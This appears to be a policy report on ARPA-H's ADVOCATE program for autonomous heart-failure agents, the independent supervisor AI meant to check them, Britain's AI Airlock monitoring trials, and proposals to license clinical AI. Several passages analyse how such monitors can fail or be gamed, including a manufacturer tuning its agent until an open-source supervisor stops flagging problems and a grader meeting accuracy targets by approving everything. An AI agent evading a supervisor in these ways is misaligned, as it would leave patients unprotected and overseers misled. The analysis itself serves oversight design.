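| Deployment | Duke University | Tests the agents in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Deployment | Kaiser Permanente | Tests them across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics |
| Outside evaluation | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Assesses technical performance and clinical outcomes |

UpDoc's award is worth up to $9.2 million, and Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are supporting its work, according to a September 2026 article by Pennic. UpDoc is one of three companies building an agent, although the headline of its announcement says ARPA-H selected it "to lead development". ARPA-H may drop some of the three companies after 12 and 24 months.

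The companies must apply to the FDA by about September 2028, within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Atman plans to use the De Novo route after a shadow deployment at one center. If the FDA made a separate supervisor one of the special controls for the first such agent, later companies would probably need one too.

### Stanford's three stages

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited proposals, describes a supervisor that assesses what the patient enters and what the agent proposes, then either lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor can stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. The stated aim is to stop relying on clinicians to approve each output.

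The supervisor therefore checks clinical agents as well as monitoring them, and it would replace a human safeguard. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, considers the supervisor the harder of the two systems to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. In the same article, the head of the American Medical Association warns that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

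Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before: outlier filtering, rule-based screening and a "deep-research auditing agent". ARPA-H has published little more detail, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose Ruth has heart failure and an agent proposes raising her spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg a day.

An outlier filter looks for unusual data or actions. It should catch a proposed dose of 500 mg, or a sudden rise in dose increases across many patients after a software update. It would probably allow Ruth's dose increase, because doctors often make the same change. It might also flag a correct treatment because few patients need it.

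The second stage could require a recent potassium result below 5.0. That would stop the increase if Ruth's last result was too old or too high. If her record shows 4.6 from last week, the increase passes this check, even if her potassium has risen since.

The auditing agent could read more widely and might find in a hospital letter that Ruth's kidneys had not tolerated a higher dose before. Stanford's system is supposed to give a rationale that people can inspect for each claim, so a clinician could see which blood tests support a claim such as "kidney function is stable". But an omission leaves no claim to inspect, and most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of AI advice were omissions.

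Now suppose the agent had earlier advised Ruth to eat less salt, and she bought a potassium chloride salt substitute. The proposed dose is ordinary, the blood test is recent, and no record mentions the substitute. All three stages could approve the increase. The auditing agent could prevent the error only if it noticed that nobody had asked Ruth what she was using instead of salt.

If the auditing agent sees only the cases that the first two stages flag, it can't catch the errors they miss. Suppose those stages flag 60% of wrong actions and the auditing agent recognizes 90% of those. The system then catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of wrong actions. Stanford could estimate how many errors the first two stages miss by sending the auditing agent a random sample of the actions they passed.

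Speed is another constraint. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under three seconds in year one and under one second in year two. A thorough audit will probably take longer. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable for a change to a daily dose, but not for advice to a patient with chest pain.

### How UpDoc's internal rules compare

In UpDoc's design for ADVOCATE, rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. This extends the approach of UpDoc's insulin app to a harder task, because treating heart failure involves several drugs that affect the kidneys, potassium and blood pressure at once. As an indication of the scale, Atman's engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses.

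Internal rules have some advantages over an outside supervisor. They apply to every action, give the same answer each time, and still work if the connection to the supervisor fails. However, the company writes and tests them, and they check one patient at a time. A supervisor that monitors thousands of patients could detect that an update had made the agent raise doses more often, even if each increase complied with the rules.

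Stanford's second stage may add little for UpDoc's agent. If both sets of rules follow the same heart failure guideline and use the same potassium result, both will allow Ruth's increase. The stage could add more for Tempus's agent, because ARPA-H's short description of that agent mentions no rules. Testers should therefore measure the supervisor's benefit separately for each agent, counting only the errors that the agent's own checks miss.

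### Four kinds of independence

A supervisor can differ from the agent it monitors in its builder, model, data, and builder's incentives. ADVOCATE separates the two most by builder and least by data.

**Organization.** Stanford does not make any of the three agents. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* allowed one organization to bid to build both an agent and the supervisor, but only with technically independent proposals. Organizations bidding to test deployment could not bid for either. The separation is incomplete. UpDoc's founders ran their earlier insulin trial at Stanford clinics, so a regulator should ask whether anyone on the supervisor team has ties to the company. The agent and supervisor teams will also develop safety benchmarks together, which gives the companies some influence over how the supervisor evaluates their products.

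**Model.** ARPA-H requires the supervisor team to develop and train its model independently, partly to limit "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree too readily. But it excludes proposals to build a foundation model from scratch, so Stanford has to start from an existing one. ARPA-H has not announced which one. If Stanford and UpDoc both chose OpenAI models, separate training would not remove the errors that both models inherited. A model from another company would help, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as shown in the experiments on shared blind spots.

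**Data.** The same health systems will supply patient records to both the agent and supervisor teams, and ARPA-H requires the teams to pool their access to data. In use, the supervisor will assess what patients tell the agent, and clinicians' feedback will train both systems. A drug missing from the shared record will be missing for both systems. The supervisor's one potential source of new information is the clinical outcomes that ARPA-H wants it to track automatically. A high potassium result a week after Ruth's dose increase could reveal the error and might prevent the same mistake in other patients.

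**Incentives.** Stanford has an advantage over a manufacturer that builds its own checker, because Stanford will not lose sales if it finds fault with an agent. But ARPA-H wants both systems to need little human help. Apadula reports in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that an amendment made a high degree of automation a primary criterion for choosing the teams. Every case the supervisor sends to a clinician makes the system less automated, so Stanford has a reason to keep referrals low. ARPA-H also funded only one supervisor team, which could make Stanford's system harder to reject if it performed poorly.

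The incentives could change after the program ends. Stanford must submit a commercialization plan. If the agents' manufacturers became its customers, they could choose the supervisor that stopped their products least often. Hospitals would have more reason to pay for a strict supervisor, though they would also have to pay clinicians to review the cases it referred.

### Who checks the supervisor

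The Applied Physics Laboratory will be the main outside check. The solicitation schedules two evaluations, starting about 9 and 21 months into the program (around June 2027 and June 2028). The first will use synthetic data and simulated patients. In the second, people will interact with the agents, and evaluators will compare the results with those of cardiologists. The evaluator must also test unusual cases to find the systems' limits.

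ARPA-H's targets are less reassuring. An agent's serious error rate must be below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second. The supervisor's "ability to ascertain accuracy" must exceed 85%, then 95%, but the solicitation doesn't define this measure. If it means the share of the agent's actions that the supervisor classifies correctly, a supervisor could meet the target by approving everything, as with the AI graders described earlier.

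The laboratory will also need enough errors to measure how often the supervisor catches them, and a test of 1,000 actions at a 3% error rate contains only about 30. It can include more by using simulated patients, provided someone other than the agent and supervisor teams chooses the errors.

A group led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) will also evaluate both the agents and "their supervisory counterparts", according to DCRI. Kaiser Permanente plans to test agents on existing records, then use them under cardiologists' oversight, and finally run a randomized trial of about 2,500 patients. Half of the patients and their physicians will have help from an agent, and the other half will receive routine care.

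Kaiser's trial could show whether the agent improves care, but it would not by itself show whether the supervisor can replace a physician, because the physicians may correct errors that the supervisor missed. Researchers could measure this by recording the supervisor's decision on each proposed action before the physician sees it, then counting the approved actions that the physician rejected.

ARPA-H also wants the FDA to qualify the supervisor as a medical device development tool, a category for tools that help evaluate devices. Qualification would involve some regulatory review, but the category seems an awkward fit because the supervisor would also decide whether an individual patient's treatment goes ahead. The FDA could reasonably ask for the evidence it would expect from a device.

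ARPA-H hopes that with that qualification, the supervisor could become the industry standard. Many hospitals would then benefit from one well-tested system, but they would also share its blind spots. ARPA-H strongly prefers the supervisor to be open source, which would let outside researchers look for those weaknesses. Open code would also let a manufacturer adjust its agent until the supervisor stopped flagging problems, so evaluators would still need secret test cases.

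### Monitoring tools in Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has already tried a simpler kind of outside monitoring through AI Airlock, a program in which companies and the agency test approaches to regulatory problems together. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a trial of FAMOS, a dashboard made by the company Newton's Tree. FAMOS tracks whether incoming data look unusual, whether an AI tool's outputs shift over time, and how often staff agree with the tool. It flags concerns for people to investigate but does not approve or stop individual results.

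Newton's Tree tested FAMOS on chest X-ray tools from Qure.ai and Annalise at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. It planned to include about 3,000 patients, and the report gives only interim results. The dashboard displayed the data with little delay. Most of the unusual images involved the patient's position, the direction of the X-ray, or objects such as jewelry. The interim results don't include the AI tools' error rates on those images, so they can't show whether the alerts helped find errors.

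The readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often as the study went on, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The MHRA suggests this may be a sign of automation bias. Glasgow's four readers were all trainees, and some worked at night or early in the morning. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and all worked normal hours. But a single reader could account for much of the change, and readers might also agree more often because they have learned when the AI is right. Finding out would require comparing their answers with the correct diagnoses.

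ADVOCATE would have less of this information, because an agent that acts alone has no human reader to agree or disagree with it, except in the cases it escalates or that a clinician later samples. Stanford's outlier filter will also need a rule for how large a change should trigger action, and MHRA found no clear method for deciding this in the British trial. A low threshold would send clinicians many harmless outliers, while a high one could let an agent get worse for weeks before anyone intervened.

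The Airlock's second phase looked at monitoring alongside product updates. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) concludes that controlled tests can't easily reproduce performance in real use, which makes monitoring after release critical. In the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, a participant reports that monitoring and change control plans worked well together in scenario-based tests. Monitoring could trigger a planned update, then help confirm that the new version was safe. Such scenarios can test whether a company responds properly to a problem it has detected, but measuring how many problems it misses requires independent review of cases that raised no alert.

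## Proposals to license clinical AI or to move testing after release

ADVOCATE's companies have to follow the FDA's existing device rules for their heart failure agents. Some doctors and policy researchers think those rules are a poor fit for such agents and want the government to license clinical AI much as it licenses doctors. Others would let products reach patients with less evidence and monitor them more closely afterward. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper draws on both ideas.

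### Licensing AI like a doctor

Writing in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal license for autonomous clinical AI, which they define as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* describes existing rules as "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", according to an extract reposted by Hodges (2026).

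Bergman described the licensing process in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, as they do for doctors in training. If it performed well enough over a set number of patients, it would receive a license for a defined scope in that setting. For example, the license might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The license would need renewal every one or two years, with monitoring in between.

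A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, within the Department of Health and Human Services, would certify these systems and charge developers fees. Medical training and specialty bodies would help set the pass marks. Bergman wants the office to assess each AI as clinics use it, because he thinks reviewing the underlying model alone misses the clinical risk.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar proposal in JAMA Health Forum. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that they would have AI tools meet the standards of doctors' certification exams, work under expert clinicians, and recertify over time. The FDA could run the system, or a new public-private board could certify tools and withdraw certification. Google develops medical AI, so it has an interest in who sets the exams.

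In a November 2025 article in JAMA Internal Medicine, Eric Bressman and colleagues described how an AI could lose its license. According to Penn LDI's summary, an AI would retake updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board would handle complaints. The board could put the AI on probation, require a fix or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its license. It would also publish a database of disciplined models. Hospitals could separately switch off an AI that missed targets they had set.

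According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper cites Patel and Blumenthal, Bergman and colleagues, and a 2025 Nature Medicine article by Freyer and colleagues, then adapts the idea of licensing to device law. The FDA would borrow the exams and supervised practice but still authorize a product, which the manufacturer could sell to any clinic. By contrast, the license Bergman and colleagues propose would cover a particular setting.

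Some groups want states to issue the licenses. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would treat autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sets out three license types, four levels of autonomy and a two-year provisional license. It would give the state 90 days to decide on a complete application, which leaves little time for an outside test unless the applicant has already arranged one. As with Utah's waivers, federal device law would still apply. Bergman would have the federal office assess clinical competence and have states regulate matters such as supervision and insurance coverage.

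### What exams and supervised practice would measure

Medical exams mainly test whether a candidate can use the information in the question. In the earlier heart failure example, an agent proposed raising Ruth's spironolactone dose without knowing that she used a salt substitute containing potassium. An exam question about this danger would have to mention the salt substitute, so it would not test whether the agent asks about one unprompted, as it must with Ruth.

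Supervised practice is a more realistic test, but clinicians who read only the agent's notes would also miss the salt substitute. Utah's reviewing doctors could similarly miss a drug that isn't in the record.

Matching the median doctor may also be too low a standard for software that treats many more people. Suppose 1,000 doctors and one agent each make a serious error in one of every 1,000 dose changes. Over a million changes, the doctors together make 1,000 errors, and so does the agent. The doctors' errors will have many different causes, but most of the agent's could affect patients who use salt substitutes, who would then face a much higher risk than the average. But the developer could prevent most of the agent's errors with one correction.

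Emanuel has since questioned whether human supervision makes AI safer. In an August 2026 JAMA essay, he and three co-authors argued that on tasks where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, having people correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", according to Medical Economics. But epocrates notes that nearly all the underlying data come from written cases and simulated tasks, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

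Even if the essay is right, a supervised period would help measure errors, provided the clinic recorded each of the agent's decisions before a clinician changed it. But supervision takes time, and Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output is "not realistic or sustainable long term".

### The case for monitoring after release

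Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for more monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy, proposed this trade at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. Innolitics argues that a study done months before launch covers one version of a product and one group of patients, and that paying for it before earning any revenue can bankrupt a company. It also argues that monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

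Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a similar problem with conventional trials. A company can update a sepsis algorithm weekly, and a generative model can change daily, so the version in a trial may no longer exist when the trial ends.

Innolitics proposed using an AI model to generate test cases that resemble each hospital's patients. Another automated step would determine the right answers, and software would compare them with the device's outputs every night. The firm sells help with building such tests, so it would gain if the FDA accepted the proposal. The model that writes the cases may also overlook the same problems as the device. If it never generates a patient who uses a salt substitute, for example, the device can pass every night even if it mishandles such patients.

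Coleman and Pencina (2025) make a more cautious proposal in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank. They call review before release "necessary but not sufficient" and would add monitoring after release for devices that have unpredictable outputs and a medium or high risk of harm.

For AI that keeps learning from new data, the manufacturer would repeat its original tests one, three, six and twelve months after a hospital starts using the device, then once a year. For language models and other AI whose design makes outputs unpredictable, hospitals would continuously track errors in real use. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a voluntary registry. Coleman and Pencina also suggest that the FDA could change a device's route to market if its manufacturer commits to monitoring, which is closer to the trade Innolitics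 wants.

Reusing the original tests is cheap because experts have already determined the right answers. The tests can detect changes in the software but not in the patients. If a hospital began treating older people with weaker kidneys, an unchanged agent would score the same on the old cases while making more errors on the new patients. Hospitals could add their own cases, but would have to pay experts to label them.

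Paragon Health Institute's later paper, *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes checking each patient's medical image before a device analyzes it. Software would compare the image with those used to train and test the device, and warn the doctor if the image was unusual. This could catch images from an unfamiliar scanner. A similar check on medical records would not help Ruth, because her record looks ordinary.

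### Objections to accepting less evidence first

The FDA already has some room to move testing after release. Lenz points to older guidance under which post-release data could support authorization when questions about a device's effectiveness remain. In her firm's experience, however, the agency has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off". She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of its new monitoring ideas.

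Accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward works only if the monitoring takes place. The FDA can order a study of a device already on sale in certain circumstances, including when the device is likely to have serious consequences for health. A heart failure agent might qualify. But Coleman and Pencina note that the FDA lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, and the registry they propose is voluntary. A company could therefore enter the market on weaker evidence and later stop contributing data, unless its authorization required it to continue.

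In its December 2025 letter to the FDA, the AHA warned that rural hospitals and others serving vulnerable patients may lack the staff to monitor AI. The AHA wants standards that make vendors responsible for how their tools perform over time.

The AHA is open to one version of the trade. It suggested that vendors with detailed monitoring plans and additional special controls could expand a device's uses with fewer 510(k) applications. It also asked the FDA to exclude decision support software from any monitoring standards. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that the FDA's looser January guidance could let many generative AI tools reach clinics without FDA review. If the FDA also granted the AHA's request, some of those tools would face neither testing before release nor monitoring afterward.

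### One heart failure agent under both approaches

The table applies each approach to the agent that proposes to raise Ruth's spironolactone dose. The licensing column combines the plan by Bergman and colleagues with the disciplinary rules by Bressman and colleagues. The monitoring column combines the FDA's possible trade with the Paragon registry.

| | Licensing | Less testing first, more monitoring |
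|---|---|---|
| Day one | The agent has passed its exams, and clinicians review its cases until it earns a license | The agent has passed a smaller set of tests and changes doses alone, while clinicians review a sample |
| After an update | The agent retakes its tests at the yearly review; monitoring has to catch problems before then | The company repeats its benchmarks, and hospitals watch for a change in patients' results |
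| After a suspected false pass | A board investigates and can order a fix or suspend the license | The manufacturer and hospitals investigate, and tell the FDA if the device seems to be at fault |

Under licensing, Ruth has a clinician from the first day who might ask about her diet. If testing moves to after release, she depends on the agent and its checker, and a later blood test may be the first sign of a problem.

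Updates are a weak point for licensing. An agent updated weekly would go through about 52 versions between yearly tests. A license could require a new test after each significant update, but the descriptions of the two plans mention only periodic tests.

Monitoring can detect a bad update sooner, but only after some patients have been harmed. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 dose increases a week across many hospitals, and 2% of those patients (40 a week) develop dangerously high potassium even when the agent works as intended. After an update, the agent stops asking about salt substitutes and the rate rises to 2.5%, or 50 a week.

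One week's results can't reveal the problem, because 50 is within the normal variation around 40. After four weeks, the total is 200 instead of the expected 160, which is very unlikely to be chance. By then, 40 additional patients have had dangerous potassium levels, or 50 if blood results take a week to arrive.

A single hospital making 20 increases a week would need almost eight years to collect as many cases. This is a strong argument for pooling results, as Coleman and Pencina propose.

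Testing the update before release could protect most of those patients. If the new error harms 0.5% of patients, a test with 600 typical patients has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the testers would have to know who used a salt substitute. They could find the error with far fewer cases by deliberately choosing patients who did, but only if someone thought of salt substitutes in advance, which monitoring blood results doesn't require.

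How quickly monitoring detects an error depends on the kind of error. High potassium shows up in a routine blood test. If the agent fails to raise a dose that a patient needs, the patient may be hospitalized two years later with what looks like ordinary heart failure. More than half of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted came over a year after clearance. Accepting less evidence before release is easier to justify for errors that a routine test reveals within days.

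Suppose Ruth's potassium comes back dangerously high. A licensing board could investigate independently, but only if someone connected the result to the agent and complained. The registry could record the result automatically. But under Coleman and Pencina's proposal, manufacturers and hospitals would review negative trends first, so that the FDA isn't overwhelmed by problems the device didn't cause. Those reviewers might blame Ruth's diet, and the FDA would never learn that the agent had failed to ask about it.

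Suspending an agent could also disrupt care for far more patients than suspending a doctor. If the agent managed 50,000 patients, all of them would lose that care on the same day. A board would need a plan for who would adjust their doses, or it might hesitate to suspend even a dangerous agent.

### Who bears the early risk

The two approaches overlap, because Bergman and colleagues want monitoring after licensing, and Coleman and Pencina want to keep the FDA's review before release. They disagree more about who should bear the risk while evidence is still limited.

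Under licensing, clinicians spend time supervising the agent and other patients wait longer to use it. If the agent is released after less testing, the earliest patients bear more of the risk. Waiting can also hurt people, since few patients with heart failure reach the target doses of their drugs. Bergman told Penn LDI that only autonomous care can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, so supporters of licensing also want agents to act alone eventually. But delay leads to more deaths only if the agent does more good than harm, and the tests are meant to establish whether it does.

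Under Bressman's plan, supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as an AI gained autonomy in lower-risk ones. This leaves open who would be liable when an agent changes a patient's heart drugs on its own, because that function is both high-risk and autonomous.

Coleman and Pencina argue that manufacturers would join the registry partly to avoid lawsuits. Courts sometimes shield a device maker when a doctor who was informed of the risks chose the device, but that defense may fail for AI that doctors can't fully assess. Yet Coleman and Pencina also suggest reducing liability for vendors that take part. This would give those vendors less reason to prevent errors and could leave injured patients with less compensation.

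### Who pays for outside testing

Bergman's office would charge developers, while Patel and Blumenthal suggest public-private partnerships. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has proposed a network of independent laboratories that would test algorithms on data from several health systems and report the results. According to Coleman and Pencina, critics fear that large technology companies and wealthy hospitals would dominate the network. Coleman and Pencina also doubt that hospitals could afford the fees.

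Another option is for each hospital to test products on its own patients. Bergman considers this essential and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program for predicting sepsis. In 2021, outside researchers found that its accuracy was "substantially worse than the performance reported by its developer". But Coleman and Pencina warn that hospitals would need different specialists for each kind of tool, and that the combined cost could far exceed the cost of developing the product.

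Suppose a test with expert graders costs $100,000. If 300 hospitals each ran it, they would spend $30 million in total. If one laboratory ran it for all of them, the total would be $100,000, or about $333 per hospital. Each hospital could then run a smaller test of whatever differs locally, such as how its records reach the agent.

The Paragon Health Institute objects that outside certification could be too expensive for rural hospitals and would assess a product at only one point in time. The cost is less of a problem if the developer pays a single fee, though the AHA notes that vendors often pass application fees on to customers. The certificate would still go out of date, so the fee would have to cover retesting after major updates.

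Insurers could pay for some of the testing. Coleman and Pencina point out that malpractice insurers gain when fewer patients are injured, and already influence medical practice through the conditions of their coverage. But an insurer loses money only when someone makes a claim, so it has less reason to look for false passes when patients and doctors mistake the resulting harm for ordinary illness.

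Developers can pay for outside testing without controlling it. In Europe, a manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which gives that body a reason to keep its customers happy. A federal office could collect the fee, choose the laboratory, and receive the results at the same time as the developer.
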